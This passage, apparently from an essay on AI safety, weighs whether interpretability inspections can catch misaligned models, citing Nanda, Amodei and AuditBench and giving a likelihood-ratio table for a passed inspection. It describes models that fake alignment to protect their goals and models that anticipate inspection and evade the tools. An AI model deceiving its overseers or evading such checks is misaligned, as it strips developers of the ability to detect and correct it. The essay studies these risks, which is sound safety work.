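Another reader thought the filter might need much less information than Nanda assumed. In this reader's view, a capable and nearly aligned model will either pretend to be aligned while protecting its present goal, or help developers correct that goal. Inspectors would then only need to know whether the general level of deception is high and rising, or low and falling. This depends on models falling into one of these two groups, but the model that runs the company's computers is in neither when the inspectors approve it.

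### The case for fuller understanding

The remaining alternative is to improve interpretability until it can support much stronger claims. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues for this in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He says developers can currently find a jailbreak only by trying it, but if they could look inside models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and determine what dangerous knowledge a model has.

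If researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could build a new system from only the parts they understood and run that instead. This would leave out the rest of the model, including any deception hidden there. A sceptic replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of the small parts they cover. Nanda thought the idea might work in principle, but that the researchers might still have misunderstood some of what they kept.

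Another respondent to the 2023 critique estimated that ambitious success would require researchers to be able to explain about 90 per cent of what training had put into a randomly chosen part of the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, the full explanation might take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Research at the time was very far from this standard, partly because people published explanations of the parts that were easiest to explain.

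No human team could check 200,000 pages closely, but large numbers of AIs working as researchers perhaps could. Nanda says he cannot predict what they would achieve, and he does not rule out a breakthrough. Developers would then have to trust the AIs' work.

In December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described how Nanda's own team at Google DeepMind had moved from the ambitious aim of reverse-engineering whole models to work that researchers can test on today's models. One of its examples was Anthropic's study of whether a Claude Sonnet model detected that it was being tested, in which the simple method of steering activations worked better than more complex ones.

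### How much a pass is worth with these gaps

Most of the objections rule out a guarantee but leave some value in a pass. Suppose that a share $u$ of misaligned models would always pass, because their goals are still harmless or because they can evade the tools. The inspection catches a share $c$ of the others. If every aligned model passes, the likelihood ratio of a pass is

$$\frac{1}{u+(1-u)(1-c)}.$$

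| | $u=0$ | $u=0.1$ | $u=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c=0.5$ | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| $c=0.999$ | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2 |

When $u$ is zero, an inspection that catches half of the misaligned models doubles the odds of alignment. This is far from a guarantee, but it could still be useful if the inspection takes few resources. Incomplete coverage limits $c$, which better tools can raise. But neither better coverage nor more detectors would help with the misaligned models that always pass. Developers could reduce $u$ by looking for goals as well as deception and by inspecting the model again after deployment.

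Some misaligned models may expect an inspection and evade the tools, but a pass is still some evidence that a model is aligned unless every misaligned model can evade them ($u = 1$). This might be the case for superintelligent systems, but there is little reason to think it is true of current ones.

A more serious objection to the filter is that behavioural tests can do the same job. If those tests already catch every misaligned model that the inspection would catch, the inspection adds nothing, however accurate it is. Developers therefore need to measure $c$ on models that have already passed good behavioural tests. In AuditBench, tools that read internals rarely did better than the best conversation tools, which suggests that the extra benefit may often be small. But the filter was meant for misaligned models that behave well in every test.

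An inspection can also make matters worse if developers relax other precautions because a model has passed, particularly if the likelihood ratio is as low as 2.
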